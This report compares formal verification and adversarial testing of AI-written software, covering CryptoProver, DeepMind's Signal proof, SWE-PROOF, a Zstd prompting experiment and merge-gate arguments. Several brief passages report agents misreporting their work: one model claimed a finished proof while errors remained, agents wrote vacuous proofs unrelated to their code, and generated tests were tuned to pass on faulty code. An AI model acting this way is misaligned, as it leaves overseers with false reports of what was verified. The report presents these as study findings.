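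In Category Labs' account, Claude Opus 4.8 missed the sender-only rule, the crash and the faulty array access when asked to review the relevant design or code. It did find the crash bug when given a formal specification and asked for a counterexample. Agents could spend days trying to prove a false statement, but often found a counterexample quickly when asked for one. The company now asks for counterexamples before a proof.

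Category Labs says it ran too few trials to draw firm conclusions. The trials are also biased towards proof, because they mostly used bugs that had already been found through proof. Some newer models found the bug in the adjustable reserve just by reading the design, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 found it only while attempting a proof.

Much of Monad remains unproved. The theorem about fees assumes seven facts about how transactions execute, and the Rust code that decides which transactions to accept has no proof yet.

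### Two different Signal projects

In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) used their AI system, CryptoProver, to verify curve25519-dalek, a library of cryptographic arithmetic that the messaging app Signal uses. The work took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in model fees with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Inc. Russia wrongly reported that the tool had verified Signal's protocol, a task it said had previously taken three specialists five months.

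The researchers left the library's Rust code unchanged. They supplied specifications for its public functions, a trusted collection of mathematical facts, and the order of the proofs. The agent wrote the specifications for the internal steps and all the remaining proofs. Letting the agent write internal specifications was safe because, as with a guessed loop invariant, if one is too weak, the proof of the public function that relies on it fails. Eight automatic checks alongside the verifier rejected changes such as new axioms or altered public specifications.

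These checks and the other tools around the model made a large difference. Without them, the same model stopped after 7.4 hours, at a cost of $1,117, and reported that it had finished, although five compiler errors and two verification errors remained. With the full system, the older Claude Opus 4.8 also completed the proof, though it took 62 hours and cost $857.

Sun and colleagues caution that the 11.4 hours can't be compared directly with the five months, because the 11.4 hours is the agent's running time after people had prepared everything it needed, while the five months is calendar time for a team. The researchers had also developed their system on the same library, in an earlier campaign that cost $1,452, so it could perform worse on an unfamiliar one. The proof shows that the functions meet their specifications, but not that the cryptography is secure or that its timing doesn't reveal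 secret data.

They also tried CryptoProver on an implementation of the cipher ChaCha20 that nobody had verified before. Given a specification people had written from the published standard, it finished in 15 minutes for $4.14. This was a much smaller job and covered only the portable code, not the versions for particular processors.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a more ambitious proof about Signal itself. Its system, AlphaProof Code, worked on the Arm machine code compiled from libsignal, the library inside the Signal app. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, agents first described the processor's instructions and memory in Lean. They then produced about 1.2 million lines on the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million connecting it to the machine code. Working on machine code removes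 the need to trust the compiler but adds a need to trust the description of the processor.

People wrote the specifications with help from several models, and experts reviewed every one, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The agents also selected 1% of the codebase for people to examine. One proved property is that messages stay protected before and after an attacker briefly gains control of a device, which is a much stronger claim than that the arithmetic is correct. The researchers put two old bugs back into the code, and the system proved that both faulty versions were insecure. This use of mutation testing shows that the specification was strong enough to exclude at least those two bugs.

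The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that the project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, the project did not cover the whole app, and DeepMind did not disclose the cost. Signal's earlier verification work made the analysis faster. Signal is also part of a separate public project, Signal Shot, which aims to verify the protocol and its Rust code in Lean.

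### Human effort, then and now

The usual benchmark for how much work verification takes is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and its proof some 200,000 lines of Isabelle. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on work specific to seL4 and the rest on tools and libraries that others could reuse. The twenty years cited by Tom's Hardware are the team's combined working time.

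That is about 23 lines of proof for every line of C. Theorem's agents needed about 36 lines of proof for each line of the textbook's statements, but CryptoProver's proof was less than half as long as the human one for the same library. It is unclear whether agents write shorter proofs than people do, but each line takes far less human time.

It is hard to say how much less, because the figures measure different things. Philipp counts hours of supervision, Theorem counts hours spent on six statements, and Sun and colleagues count the agent's running time. The properties proved range from the absence of overflows to the secrecy of messages. The newer projects also used provers and libraries that took others many years to build, and none of their figures includes keeping the proofs valid as the software changes.

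All the figures for time and money are self-reported. Theorem has an interest in showing that verification takes little of either, and two of CryptoProver's developers are affiliated with &Truth, a verification start-up with the same interest. The proofs are easier to check than these figures, because Philipp and Sun and colleagues have published their code and proofs, so anyone with the right verifier can rerun the check.

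## Which does better when both are tried on the same tasks?

The projects described so far can't show whether proof works better than testing, because each team chose its own software and nobody wrote the same program again with tests alone. A fair comparison would give one agent the same tasks with each method, allow equal effort, and judge the results by a standard that favours neither. The closest studies all fall short in some way, so their headline numbers need careful reading.

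### Turning bug reports into proof tasks

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) adds a formal specification, a program and a proof to each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so either the hidden tests or a verifier can check an agent's work. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib cuts off part of some histograms because it calculates the edges of the plot from a simplified outline. The specification requires that no point lie outside the four edges and that each edge touch a point, which is the specification of the largest number in an array applied in four directions.

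Verifying every function that a fix calls, directly or indirectly, would be too much work, so the system that builds the benchmark verifies only the code that changes. It describes the existing functions with axioms, which are assumed true without proof and are therefore part of the trusted base. In the Matplotlib task, one axiom is that a certain function returns every point in its original order when simplification is turned off.

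The system also rewrites the fix, and the faulty original, in a language that a verifier can check. It does this for three verifiers: Nagini, which checks Python with type declarations; Velvet, which works inside Lean; and Lean itself, where an agent writes the proof. A task enters the benchmark only if it passes a series of checks, including these:

- The verifier accepts the corrected program and rejects the faulty original under the same specification.
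- The verifier rejects at least 80% of the mutants of the corrected program. In practice it rejected about 99% of some 25,000 mutants.
- Fuzzing the existing functions turns up no input that breaks an axiom.
- The corrected program and the project's own repaired code agree on a large set of generated inputs, usually at least 100,000.
- Language models fail to find a wrong program that meets the specification, a conflict between the specification and the bug report, or a way to work out the project's fix from the specification.

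No proof connects the verified program to the Python code that runs, so the benchmark relies on tests and language-model reviewers for that step. For Velvet and Lean, the comparison with the project's code uses a Python translation of the verified program, which Ma and colleagues consider the weakest part of the guarantee. Proving that the reference programs met their specifications took 8.4 hours of verifier time, while testing the specifications on 23,482 deliberately right and wrong programs took 87 hours.

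The same system built proof tasks for 242 of the 266 Python tasks in the harder SWE-bench Pro. Another 22 failed with every verifier because their fixes changed nothing that a precondition or postcondition can describe. Most of those fixes only renamed or moved code.

### What rose from 85% to 95%

In the paper's best-known result, a correct formal specification raised the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved from 85% to 95%. A patch resolves a task if it passes all the hidden tests, which typically include one that failed before the fix and about 50 that already passed. Both percentages are therefore test scores, not rates of successful proof.

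The table below gives these scores, together with the scores under a stricter check. Ranges cover the three verifiers.

| What the agent had | Passes hidden tests | Also passes a stricter check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 85.0% | 58.2% | search for failing inputs |
| A verifier, and its own specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% | proof |
| The places to edit | 88.2% | – | – |
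| The places to edit, a verifier and its own specification | – | 89.6–92.0% | proof |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% | proof |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% | search for failing inputs |

For each patch in the first row that passed the hidden tests, a language model tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the project's own fix would pass. It succeeded for 31.5% of those patches, which lowered the score by 26.8 points. The claim that a quarter of test-passing patches are flawed comes from this result, but "nearly a third" would be more accurate, because 26.8% is the share of all 500 tasks, including those whose patches had already failed.

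This search found the faults by writing better tests, much as SWE-ABS did, and used no verifier, although Ma and colleagues present the result as evidence that verification catches what tests miss. The result shows that the hidden tests are weak, and that an attacker who studies each patch separately can write stronger ones. Some of the rejected patches may also be acceptable, because a bug report can leave open a choice that the project's fix happens to settle.

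The rise to 95% isn't clear evidence for proof either, because the specification gave the agent extra information. The agents that wrote the specification had seen the project's fix and the hidden tests, and they made it strict enough that a program meeting it should pass those tests. It also showed which functions to change, which alone raised the score from 85.0% to 88.2%. The specification and the verifier together added about seven more points. Agents given the structured English specification, with no verifier, scored highest on the hidden tests, at 97.8%. A precise statement of the requirement clearly helped, but on this measure it didn't need to be in a formal language.

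The formal specifications look better under the stricter checks. Scores with them fell by an average of 0.9 points when the agent also had to prove its program correct, while the score with the English specification fell by 17.8 points after a search for failing inputs. Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap left by weak tests. However, the two groups faced different checks. With a formal specification, the verifier checked a program written in the verifier's own language, and three language models then judged whether the Python patch did the same thing. Those patches did not have to pass the search for failing inputs.

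The agent given only the bug report and the agent given an English specification faced the same search, and the specification raised the score from 58.2% to 80.0%. This contradicts the paper's statement that a structured specification without formal checking brings none of the benefit. The experiment doesn't measure how many more faulty patches a proof, which covers every input, would have stopped.

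### The specifications agents wrote for themselves

An agent working on new software doesn't have a correct specification to start from. When Claude had to write its own specification and verify a program against it, it resolved no more tasks than it did unaided. The obstacle was the specification, which often left out too much to expose a mistake. The agent could usually prove that its program met the specification, and requiring a successful proof changed the score by at most 1.6 points.

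Ma and colleagues also asked the agent for a specification without a patch. Three language-model auditors examined each one, and on average 56% passed. The most common fault by far, in about 42% of cases, was omitting part of the required behaviour. For example, a bug report might ask a program to accept a new date format, which affects both the function that reads dates and the one that prints them. If the specification described the reading function correctly but omitted the printing function, the agent could complete its proof while the program still printed dates wrongly.

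The paper calls this a failure of faithfulness. It is partly due to scale, since a specification for a single sorting function can't leave out another function. About 13% of specifications forbade correct behaviour. Less than 4% covered the right function but allowed wrong outputs from it, as the faulty sorting specifications did.

The auditors rejected 92% of the specifications for unresolved tasks and 51% of those for resolved ones. Better specifications may lead to better patches, but difficult tasks could also cause both to fail. The second figure shows that Claude often wrote a patch that passed the hidden tests even when its specification was faulty.

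One result suggests that agents can benefit from writing their own specifications when they know where to edit. Claude scored 88.2% when it knew only where to edit, and about 91% on average when it also had to write a specification and prove its program correct. The improvement makes sense, because knowing which functions to change would help an agent avoid the most common fault. But the difference is about 15 tasks, and the higher score comes from one run with each verifier. All these results come from a single model.

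### Telling an agent which method to use

Developers can also name a tool in the prompt and leave the rest to the agent. In September 2026, a programmer tested whether this helps by having OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, implement the compression format Zstandard (Zstd) in Rust. The agent had the published standard but not the tests used to score its work. The basic prompt gave no advice about checking the program. The other prompts added a short instruction, for example to use Lean 4, fuzzing or property-based testing.

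There were 26 prompts and four "skills", which are files of instructions that an agent can open while it works. Each ran 80 times at each of two effort levels, for a total of 4,800 runs. The main measure was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

No prompt did dramatically better than the others, and only eight of the other 29 conditions ranked above the basic prompt. Small differences in rank mean little, because one of those eight was "Make no mistakes", which the programmer had included as a joke and which didn't noticeably change what the agents did.

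The instructions made so little difference because the agents relied mostly on ordinary tests and used the named tool superficially, whichever tool the prompt named. Agents told to use Verus proved statements about arithmetic that had no connection to their program. Some of these proofs were vacuous. In one, the agent assumed that each of three numbers was greater than zero and no larger than a limit, then concluded the same thing with the numbers in a different order.

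Other agents used automatic solvers to prove facts related to a formula and then coded the formula wrongly. Zstd builds a number from two bytes and adds 32,512 to it:

```
correct:  byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00
written:  byte1 + (byte2 << 8) | 0x7F00
```

The second line combines the bits with "or" instead of adding them. If the first byte is 0 and the second is 1, the correct answer is 32,768, but the faulty version gives 32,512. The two versions agree only when the second byte is 0 or 128, so almost any test with an independently calculated answer would have caught the mistake. The proofs did not catch it because they weren't about the code that ran.

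Kani, another verifier for Rust, checked the actual Zstd code in some runs. In one of its 160 runs, it found a non-trivial bug that the agent then fixed.

The agents did not use testing techniques much better. A Zstd decoder has to read some bitstreams in the opposite order from the one in which the encoder wrote them, and agents often failed to do this. Their tests missed the mistake because the inputs were palindromes, which are the same in both directions. In one run, the agent identified bit order as a risk, derived it again independently and reviewed its code, but still failed because its test used a palindrome. A round-trip proof like lean-zip's would also miss this mistake if the encoder and decoder used the same wrong order.

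Agents that were told to fuzz mostly sent random bytes, which the program rejected as invalid before reaching any difficult code. They generated random inputs with a realistic structure in only 10 of 160 runs, and five of those 10 runs found real bugs. That is a promising rate, though the agents that chose this approach may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Differential testing ranked third from the bottom. Agents attempted some form of it in 135 of 160 runs, but none wrote two complete implementations. When they wrote part of the program twice, they tended to repeat the same mistake, so the two versions agreed. This supports the suspicion that two programs from one language model have many of the same faults.

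In the Zstd experiment, naming a method was not enough to make the agents use it well. The result is weak evidence about the methods themselves, because the agents rarely applied them to the parts of the program where bugs were likely. The agents had to decide for themselves what was worth proving, whereas CryptoProver's agent started from specifications that people had supplied.

The highest-ranked condition was a short skill that the programmer had written. It told agents to list likely mistakes first and then choose inputs for which a correct and an incorrect version would give different results. Agents followed only some of these instructions, and the skill's lead over the other conditions was too small to support strong conclusions.

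The scoring may also have favoured testing. The hidden tests covered cases that are fairly easy to derive from the standard, so a proof that ruled out a very rare fault would not have raised the score. The programmer cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking and describes such write-ups as quick and only lightly checked.

### When no proof turns up

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that test scores no longer provide enough information about leading models. On 20 tasks from the Lean benchmark VERINA, successive models reached or approached a 100% pass rate on the tests, but the share of tasks for which they produced a proof stayed in single figures.

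The test and proof scores measure different abilities. For the test score, a model wrote a program from a specification. For the proof score, it had to prove that the benchmark's reference program met the specification. The proof score did not cover the programs the models wrote, including those that passed the tests, so it does not show that more than 90% of them were faulty or that the models couldn't prove them correct.

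A larger experiment in the same paper does test and prove the same programs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote a program for all 189 VERINA tasks and for the 153 tasks of another Lean benchmark, VeriBench. If a program passed the tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct. If those failed, it had up to 50 more to prove that some input broke the specification. The results for the two models together were:

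| Outcome | VERINA | VeriBench |
|---|---|---|
| Never compiled | 82 | 89 |
| Failed a test | 18 | 113 |
| Passed the tests and proved right | 64 | 2 |
| Passed the tests and proved wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, with no proof either way | 214 | 102 |

Of the 382 programs that passed the tests, the models proved 66 correct and none wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues call the result for the other 316, where the models found no proof either way, "prover-limited". They accept that most of these programs are probably correct, but argue that having no machine-checked evidence is itself a problem for anyone who has to rely on the code.

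A failed search for a proof is weak evidence that a program is wrong if the search usually fails for correct programs too. Suppose 950 of 1,000 programs that pass their tests are correct and 50 are wrong, and a model can prove one in five of the correct ones. It proves 190 programs correct and leaves 810 unproved, including all 50 wrong ones. Wrong programs then make up about 6% of the unproved programs, compared with 5% of the original 1,000.

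If the model could prove nine in ten of the right programs, only 145 programs would remain unproved, and 50 of them, about a third, would be wrong. A missing proof would then be a good reason to inspect a program. As models get better at proof, a missing proof therefore becomes stronger evidence of an error. The calculation assumes that the specification is right and that wrong programs are no easier to test than right ones.

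It is also unclear why the models proved no program wrong. The programs may all have been right, or the models may have missed some faults, since a disproof requires finding a bad input and proving that the program mishandles it. The study used older models and limited each reply to 4,096 tokens, or fragments of words, which leaves little room for a long proof. Newer models with better tools have completed much larger proofs.

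The tests rejected 131 programs, and the proof stage found no faults that the tests had missed. This doesn't show that testing is better, because the tests ran first and the models never tried to disprove the programs that failed.

Amrollahi and colleagues also wrote Lean specifications by hand for six bugs from SWE-bench. In each case, the faulty code passed the project's existing tests but violated the specification. One bug was in the mathematics library SymPy, in a function that generates the derangements of a list (the reorderings that leave no element in its original place). The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. Given the list 1, 0, it therefore accepted 1, 0 as a derangement, although neither number had moved.

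This comparison is unfair to tests, because the people who wrote the specifications already knew about the bugs and the people who wrote the tests didn't. A single test with the list 1, 0, written from the same bug report, would also have exposed the mistake. The specification also covers every other unsorted list, but it is deliberately incomplete, so a function that rejected every candidate would satisfy it. The researchers chose the six examples for clarity from about twenty attempts, so the examples don't show how often the approach works.

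### Cedar's 25 bugs

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which human engineers used both formal verification and testing on the same software. Cedar is an Amazon Web Services language for writing rules about who may do what in an application, such as a rule that lets people do anything with their own to-do lists.

The team wrote Cedar's main components twice, first as a 1,673-line model in Lean and again as 15,693 lines of production code in Rust. The engineers proved facts about the model, for example that a rule forbidding access always overrides a rule permitting it. They then used differential testing to compare the two versions on millions of generated rules and requests. For parts with no Lean model, such as the parser that reads the rules, they used property-based testing.

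Building the model and proving its properties found four bugs in the validator, which checks rules for errors before anyone uses them. Testing found 21 more, 10 by differential testing and 11 by property-based testing.

Testing found 21 bugs and the proofs found 4, but these counts are not directly comparable because the methods examined different code. Eight of the 21 bugs were in the parser and the formatter, which have no Lean model, so the proofs could not have found them. The proofs found more bugs per line of code, with one for every 133 lines of the validator's 532-line model, while testing found one for every 747 lines of Rust. This ratio is no better for comparing the methods, because the Lean model and the Rust code differ in detail as well as length.

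The order of the work also affects the counts, because each bug is credited only to the method that found it first. Property-based testing, which checked that rules accepted by the validator never cause type errors, found three bugs before the team had finished proving the same property of the model. If the model contained any of the same mistakes, the team would have found them later through the proof.

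The two counts are also not independent. Differential testing used the Lean model as its oracle, so the ten bugs it found depended on the formal work as well as on testing. In some cases the model was wrong, as when it rejected "::", a valid internet address.

The bugs also differ greatly in importance. Two of the ten bugs found by differential testing were mismatched function names, such as "lt" in one version and "lessThan" in the other. One of the four bugs found through proof made the validator run forever on certain inputs. The engineers found it because Lean requires a proof that every function terminates. The test generator was extremely unlikely to produce an input that triggered the bug, so testing missed it.

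Disselkoen and colleagues list eight other bugs that their generated tests missed. Two needed inputs that the generators failed to produce, three involved malformed input that the generators weren't designed to create, and three were in functions that the tests never called. Five of the eight were in parsers and public interfaces, which the proofs didn't cover either.

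## Why might adversarial tests for every feature make progress monotonic?

Agents can change a program many times a day, so a team also needs to know whether each new version is at least as good as the one before. According to one argument, adversarial tests can ensure this if they come with every feature:

1. An agent or a programmer writes a new feature.
2. An independent adversary, which may be another agent, tries to make the feature fail.
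3. Every failure it finds becomes a permanent test, and the author repairs the code.
4. A merge gate rejects any later change that fails a test in the suite.

A fault that the adversary has caught can't return without failing its test, and the suite gets stricter with every feature. Progress should therefore be monotonic, meaning that the software only gets better.

No single author seems to have made the whole argument, but its parts are familiar. Beck (2002), in *Test-Driven Development*, compares programming to winding a heavy bucket up a well. A ratchet lets the person turning the crank rest without losing the bucket, and tests are the ratchet's teeth. Once a test passes, Beck writes, "we know it is working, now and forever". The Extreme Programming website XP123 applies the same image to a team's shared build, which preserves each person's progress and is a forerunner of the merge gate.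 Industrial Logic's *Shortest Longest Red* describes a later, stricter workflow of Beck's that automatically deletes any code that fails its tests.

Beck's programmers write their own tests, because they can't wait 20 times a day for somebody else to write one. AI agents make a separate adversary more practical. In Block's *Adversarial Cooperation In Code Synthesis* (2025), a "player" agent writes the code and a "coach" agent checks it against the requirements, and both start afresh on every turn. levon003's *Verification-driven development* summarizes a similar method by a developer called Doll, in which a separate model with no memory of the work criticizes the code.

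*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) comes closest to making the full argument. An agent uses the product as a customer would and fixes what breaks. A fresh evaluator with no knowledge of the implementation then tests the change, and a fixed set of regression tests checks that the system is at least as good as before. The paper reports "monotonically improving quality gates" because pass rates rose to 100% in practice, but this doesn't prove that they couldn't have fallen.

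### What the gate guarantees

Let *T* be a test suite and A(*T*) the set of programs that pass every test in it. If a later suite *T*′ contains all of *T*, then:

```
T ⊆ T′  implies  A(T′) ⊆ A(T)
```

A program that passes every test in *T*′ also passes every test in *T*, because *T*′ contains every test in *T*. Adding tests can therefore only shrink the set of acceptable programs or leave it unchanged.

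The gate accepts a version only if it passes the current test suite, which includes every test added so far. The number of tests passed therefore never falls from one accepted version to the next. By that measure, progress is monotonic, even if the code's author is careless.

But the software is only one of the programs that pass the suite, and it can get worse even as that set shrinks. Suppose the suite for a function that returns the larger of two numbers has one test, the pair (3, 5). The programs that pass include the correct one, the one that compares by subtracting, the one that always returns *b* and the one that always returns 5. Adding the pair (7, 2) eliminates the last two. If an agent then replaces the correct program with the subtracting one, the gate accepts the change, although the suite is stricter than it was at the start.

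The same thing can happen to a program that starts out faulty. Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on 5 of its 100 possible inputs. The adversary finds two of them, and both become tests. The author fixes these two but breaks ten untested inputs that used to work. The new version passes the whole suite, yet it fails on 13 inputs instead of 5.

A repair can reduce the number of faulty inputs and still cause users more failures. Suppose it fixes ten inputs that each come up once a year but breaks one that comes up every day. There are then nine fewer faulty inputs, but users see 365 failures a year instead of ten.

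One of the search methods in *SpecBench* always keeps the program with the best score on the visible tests, so that score can't fall. This is less strict than a merge gate, because a new best program may fail a test that the old one passed. OpenAI's agent Codex had a larger shortfall on the hidden tests with this method than with either of the other two. With another agent, OpenCode, the method did better than a search that explored several branches. Keeping the best visible score is therefore not harmful in itself, but it doesn't guarantee a good hidden score.

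A gate also can't ensure that the software improves, because a gate that rejected every change would keep it from getting worse without making it any better. Block makes the stronger claim that its pair of agents, by returning repeatedly to the requirements, "always makes progress towards its goal". But Block usually stops the agents after ten turns, and acknowledges that they can run out of turns without a satisfactory solution.

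In one experiment, Block withheld the coach's feedback. The player found something to improve in each of four rounds, but the finished program, a viewer for code repositories, couldn't load a repository. With feedback, the system produced a viewer that met all the requirements. This suggests that outside criticism helps, although Block compared the two setups on only one application.

### Why each feature needs its own tests

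Tests for old features don't check whether a new one works. If an agent adds a button for exporting a report and the button does nothing, every old test still passes. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend the same feature in several stages, therefore runs two test suites after each stage. One tests the behaviour that the stage was supposed to add, so an agent that does nothing fails it. The other tests behaviour that already worked, which catches an agent that breaks something else while adding the feature. But the benchmark only measures the agents and doesn't undo a failed stage, so the next stage starts from faulty code that a merge gate would have kept out.

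Testing each feature when it arrives slows the growth of faults but does not stop it. Suppose every new feature brings ten faults, and the adversary attacks it once and finds nine, leaving one. After 50 features the program has 50 faults. That is far fewer than the 500 it would have had without an adversary, but the total has risen with every feature, even though the program passes all 450 tests added to the suite.

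The result is much better if the adversary attacks the whole program in every round, so that it has another chance to find what it missed. Let *R* be the number of faults left after a round, *k* the number that each feature adds, and *d* the share of existing faults that the adversary finds. The next round starts with *R* + *k* faults and leaves a share 1 − *d* of them. The total settles where a round leaves as many faults as the previous one did:

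```
R = (1 − d)(R + k)
R = k(1 − d)/d
R = 10 × 0.1/0.9 ≈ 1.1
```

The number of faults levels off quickly, with 1 fault after the first round, 1.1 after the second and 1.11 after the third. After that, the program can keep growing without accumulating faults.

This depends on the generous assumptions that repairs add no faults and that the adversary's finds are independent, meaning that a fault it missed in one round is as easy to find in the next as any other. The table shows how much these assumptions matter, with ten new faults per feature in every case.

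| What the adversary does | Faults after 50 features |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 |
| Attacks each new feature once and finds 90% | 50 |
| Attacks the whole program every round and finds 90% | 1.1 |
| The same, but one repair in five adds a fault | 3.9 |
| The same, but every repair adds a fault | 500 |
| The same, with clean repairs, but it can never find one fault in 20 | 26 |

The last row is the most important for AI agents. If one fault in 20 is of a kind that the adversary never detects, half a fault per feature stays in the program permanently, which adds up to 25 faults after 50 features. Raising the adversary's success rate on all other faults from 90% to 99% would only reduce the total from about 26 to about 25. Adding a second adversary that misses different kinds of faults would help far more than making the first more thorough.

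Attacking every feature in every round also takes more work. Over 50 rounds, an adversary that attacks only the new feature makes 50 attacks, while one that attacks every existing feature makes 1 + 2 + … + 50, or 1,275.

### Features that fail together

Some faults appear only when features are combined. *Coding Rationally*, an essay on test-driven development, describes a drawing program with a test for rectangles and a test for turquoise things. Both tests pass, but when a user asks for a turquoise rectangle, the program draws an absurd, unrelated picture.

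With *n* features there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten features make 45 pairs, 50 make 1,225 and 100 make 4,950. The 51st feature adds 50 pairs, one with each existing feature. If one pair in ten contains a fault, 50 features have about 122 faults between pairs, in addition to the 500 within individual features. At these rates, pairs contribute more faults than individual features once there are more than 201 features. An adversary that tests each feature separately finds none of the faults between pairs, however many rounds it gets.

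Many features are unrelated, so the adversary needn't test every pair equally. Roy devotes half of all test scenarios to combinations of features and says most new bugs turn up there. Another 30% test a single feature, and the remaining 20% try things the product can't yet do, to find out what is missing.

*SpecBench*, whose hidden tests combine features, offers some evidence that agents struggle with combinations. The 90th-percentile shortfall on the hidden tests, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The researchers suggest that the connections between features multiply much faster than the tests of single features. But size was only a rough guide, since some small tasks also caused trouble and some large ones were easy to divide into separate parts.

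### Required theorems instead of tests

A merge gate can require proofs as well as tests. If each feature comes with new theorems and nobody removes the old ones, the set of acceptable programs shrinks, as it does with tests, because any program that satisfies the longer list also satisfies the shorter one.

The requirements differ in how much they cover. In the example with 100 inputs, a theorem that the program gives the right answer on every input would have ruled out the repair that broke ten of them. A theorem can also cover many combinations at once. With 50 shapes and 50 colours, the statement that every shape appears in its own form and in the chosen colour covers all 2,500 pairs, including turquoise rectangles. But colours can still go wrong if the specification describes only shapes.

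A gate that requires proofs may also reject a correct program, because a failed proof, unlike a valid failing test, may mean only that the proof needs repair. Suppose an agent changes the program that finds the largest number in an array so that it reads the array from last to first. The program is still correct and would pass all the old tests, but its loop invariant, that *m* is the largest of the first *i* numbers, is now false. The verifier rejects the program until somebody changes the invariant to describe the numbers at the end of the array.

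A gate with correct tests therefore accepts every correct program, but it also lets some wrong ones through. Requiring proofs keeps out every program that violates the theorems, but can also exclude many correct programs. In the experiment by Amrollahi and colleagues, a gate that required proofs would have rejected about five in six of the programs that passed their tests. An author who can't prove a theorem may also be tempted to weaken it.

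A team could avoid some of these delays by combining the two gates. Following Kim's approach of testing and proving the same property, the team could require a property-based test from the start and add the theorem to the gate once somebody has proved it.

### When the verifier is the adversary

In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a computer writes the program and a verifier supplies the adversarial tests. MIT's *Introduction to Program Synthesis* credits the key ideas to a 2006 paper by Armando Solar-Lezama and four colleagues.

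Program synthesis means finding a program that meets a given specification. Le Goues (2020), in *Lecture Notes*, writes the problem as a single formula, where φ is the specification:

```
∃P. ∀x. φ(x, P(x))
```

In words, there is a program *P* such that for every input *x*, the output *P*(*x*) meets the specification. The words "every input" make the search difficult, because checking each possible program on all inputs would take far too long. The method searches with a short list of inputs instead and extends the list only when it has to:

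1. Find a program that meets the specification on every input in the list.
2. Ask the verifier for any input at all on which this program violates the specification.
3. If the verifier finds one, add it to the list and go back to the first step.
4. If the verifier proves that there is no such input, stop.

One example is the function that returns the larger of two 32-bit numbers. Its specification, the same one used in its proof, is that the result is at least as large as each input and equal to one of them.

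| Candidate program | Pairs it had to get right | Verifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always return *a* | none | fails on (3, 5) |
| Always return *b* | (3, 5) | fails on (5, 3) |
| Return *a* if *a* − *b* > 0, otherwise *b* | (3, 5), (5, 3) | fails on (2,000,000,000, −2,000,000,000) |
| Return *a* if *a* ≥ *b*, otherwise *b* | all three | no pair fails |

Three tests were enough to reach a program that is right for all 2⁶⁴ pairs, but the guarantee comes from the verifier's last answer.

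Every counterexample eliminates at least the program it refutes, so the set of remaining candidates gets strictly smaller in each round. If there are finitely many candidates, the loop must end, either with a correct program or with no candidates left, which means that none of the original candidates meets the specification. With infinitely many candidates, the loop may run forever.

The user can reduce the number of candidates by supplying a sketch, a partial program with holes for the computer to fill. Padhye and Aldrich (2021) also describe a more general version that builds programs from a set of components without a sketch.

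The loop ends in a proof only if the verifier covers every input. Aldrich, Le Goues and Padhye note that the inputs it checks are usually bounded. For example, a verifier might check a sorting program on every list of up to four numbers, but that wouldn't prove the program can sort lists of five. Course slides from the University of Washington also list weaker, bounded guarantees among the method's drawbacks. A verifier also proves nothing if it runs out of time.

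The same limit applies when the adversary is a fuzzer or a language model. Doll's loop ends when the coding agent judges that 75% of the critic's complaints are mistaken. That may be a sensible time to stop, but it doesn't show that the code has no faults left.

### Five conditions

A synthesis program has a fixed specification and never discards a counterexample. A software team that wants the same steady progress from a merge gate has to make sure of these things itself:

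- The tests are correct.
- Nobody removes or weakens a test.
- A test gives the same result each time it runs on the same program.
- The requirements stay the same.
- The adversary is independent of the code's author.

An incorrect test can keep a fault in the software. If a test expects the larger of −7 and 3 to be −7, the gate rejects the correct function and accepts a faulty one that returns −7. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens when a model writes tests from faulty code. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three open-source Python projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed and some other test could detect.

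Between 8% and 17% of the model's tests, depending on the project, passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and exposed the fault. This outcome was more likely because the model revised each test until it passed on the code it had been given, as existing tools do. An adversary that works from the specification instead tries to make the code fail.

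*ExecCritic* (2026) describes a system for repairing known bugs that keeps a new test only if it fails on the faulty version. This rules out tests that enforce the bug, but not tests that expect a different wrong answer, since those also fail on the faulty version. Adversaries can also raise false alarms. In *Agentic testing*, the write-up of the experiment with the compression format Zstd, Luu describes an agent that modelled part of its program in Alloy, a tool for checking designs. Alloy found a counterexample that depended on an 8-bit number overflowing. The real program used 64-bit numbers, so the failure couldn't happen, and the agent's precaution against it only made the code more complicated. Somebody therefore has to check each proposed test against the specification before it becomes permanent.

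Removing a test enlarges the set of acceptable programs, and the fault that the test once caught can return. Models that write new tests after a change don't reliably keep the old ones. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) examined 8,585 programs whose behaviour had changed and found that, on average, the models wrote 9.7 new tests for each program and dropped 8.8 that had been valid before the change. Some of the dropped tests may have needed to change with the program, but the models mostly wrote new tests instead of adapting them. The suite still grew slightly, so a team that tracked only the number of tests would not have noticed the loss.

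*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that controls coding agents, shows how a project can protect its tests. The project's test suite includes 47 known defects, so a change that brings any of them back fails immediately. Another check flags tests whose only assertions are inside a loop, because such a test passes without checking anything if the loop never runs. To confirm that this check still works, the project includes a deliberately vacuous test that the check must flag.

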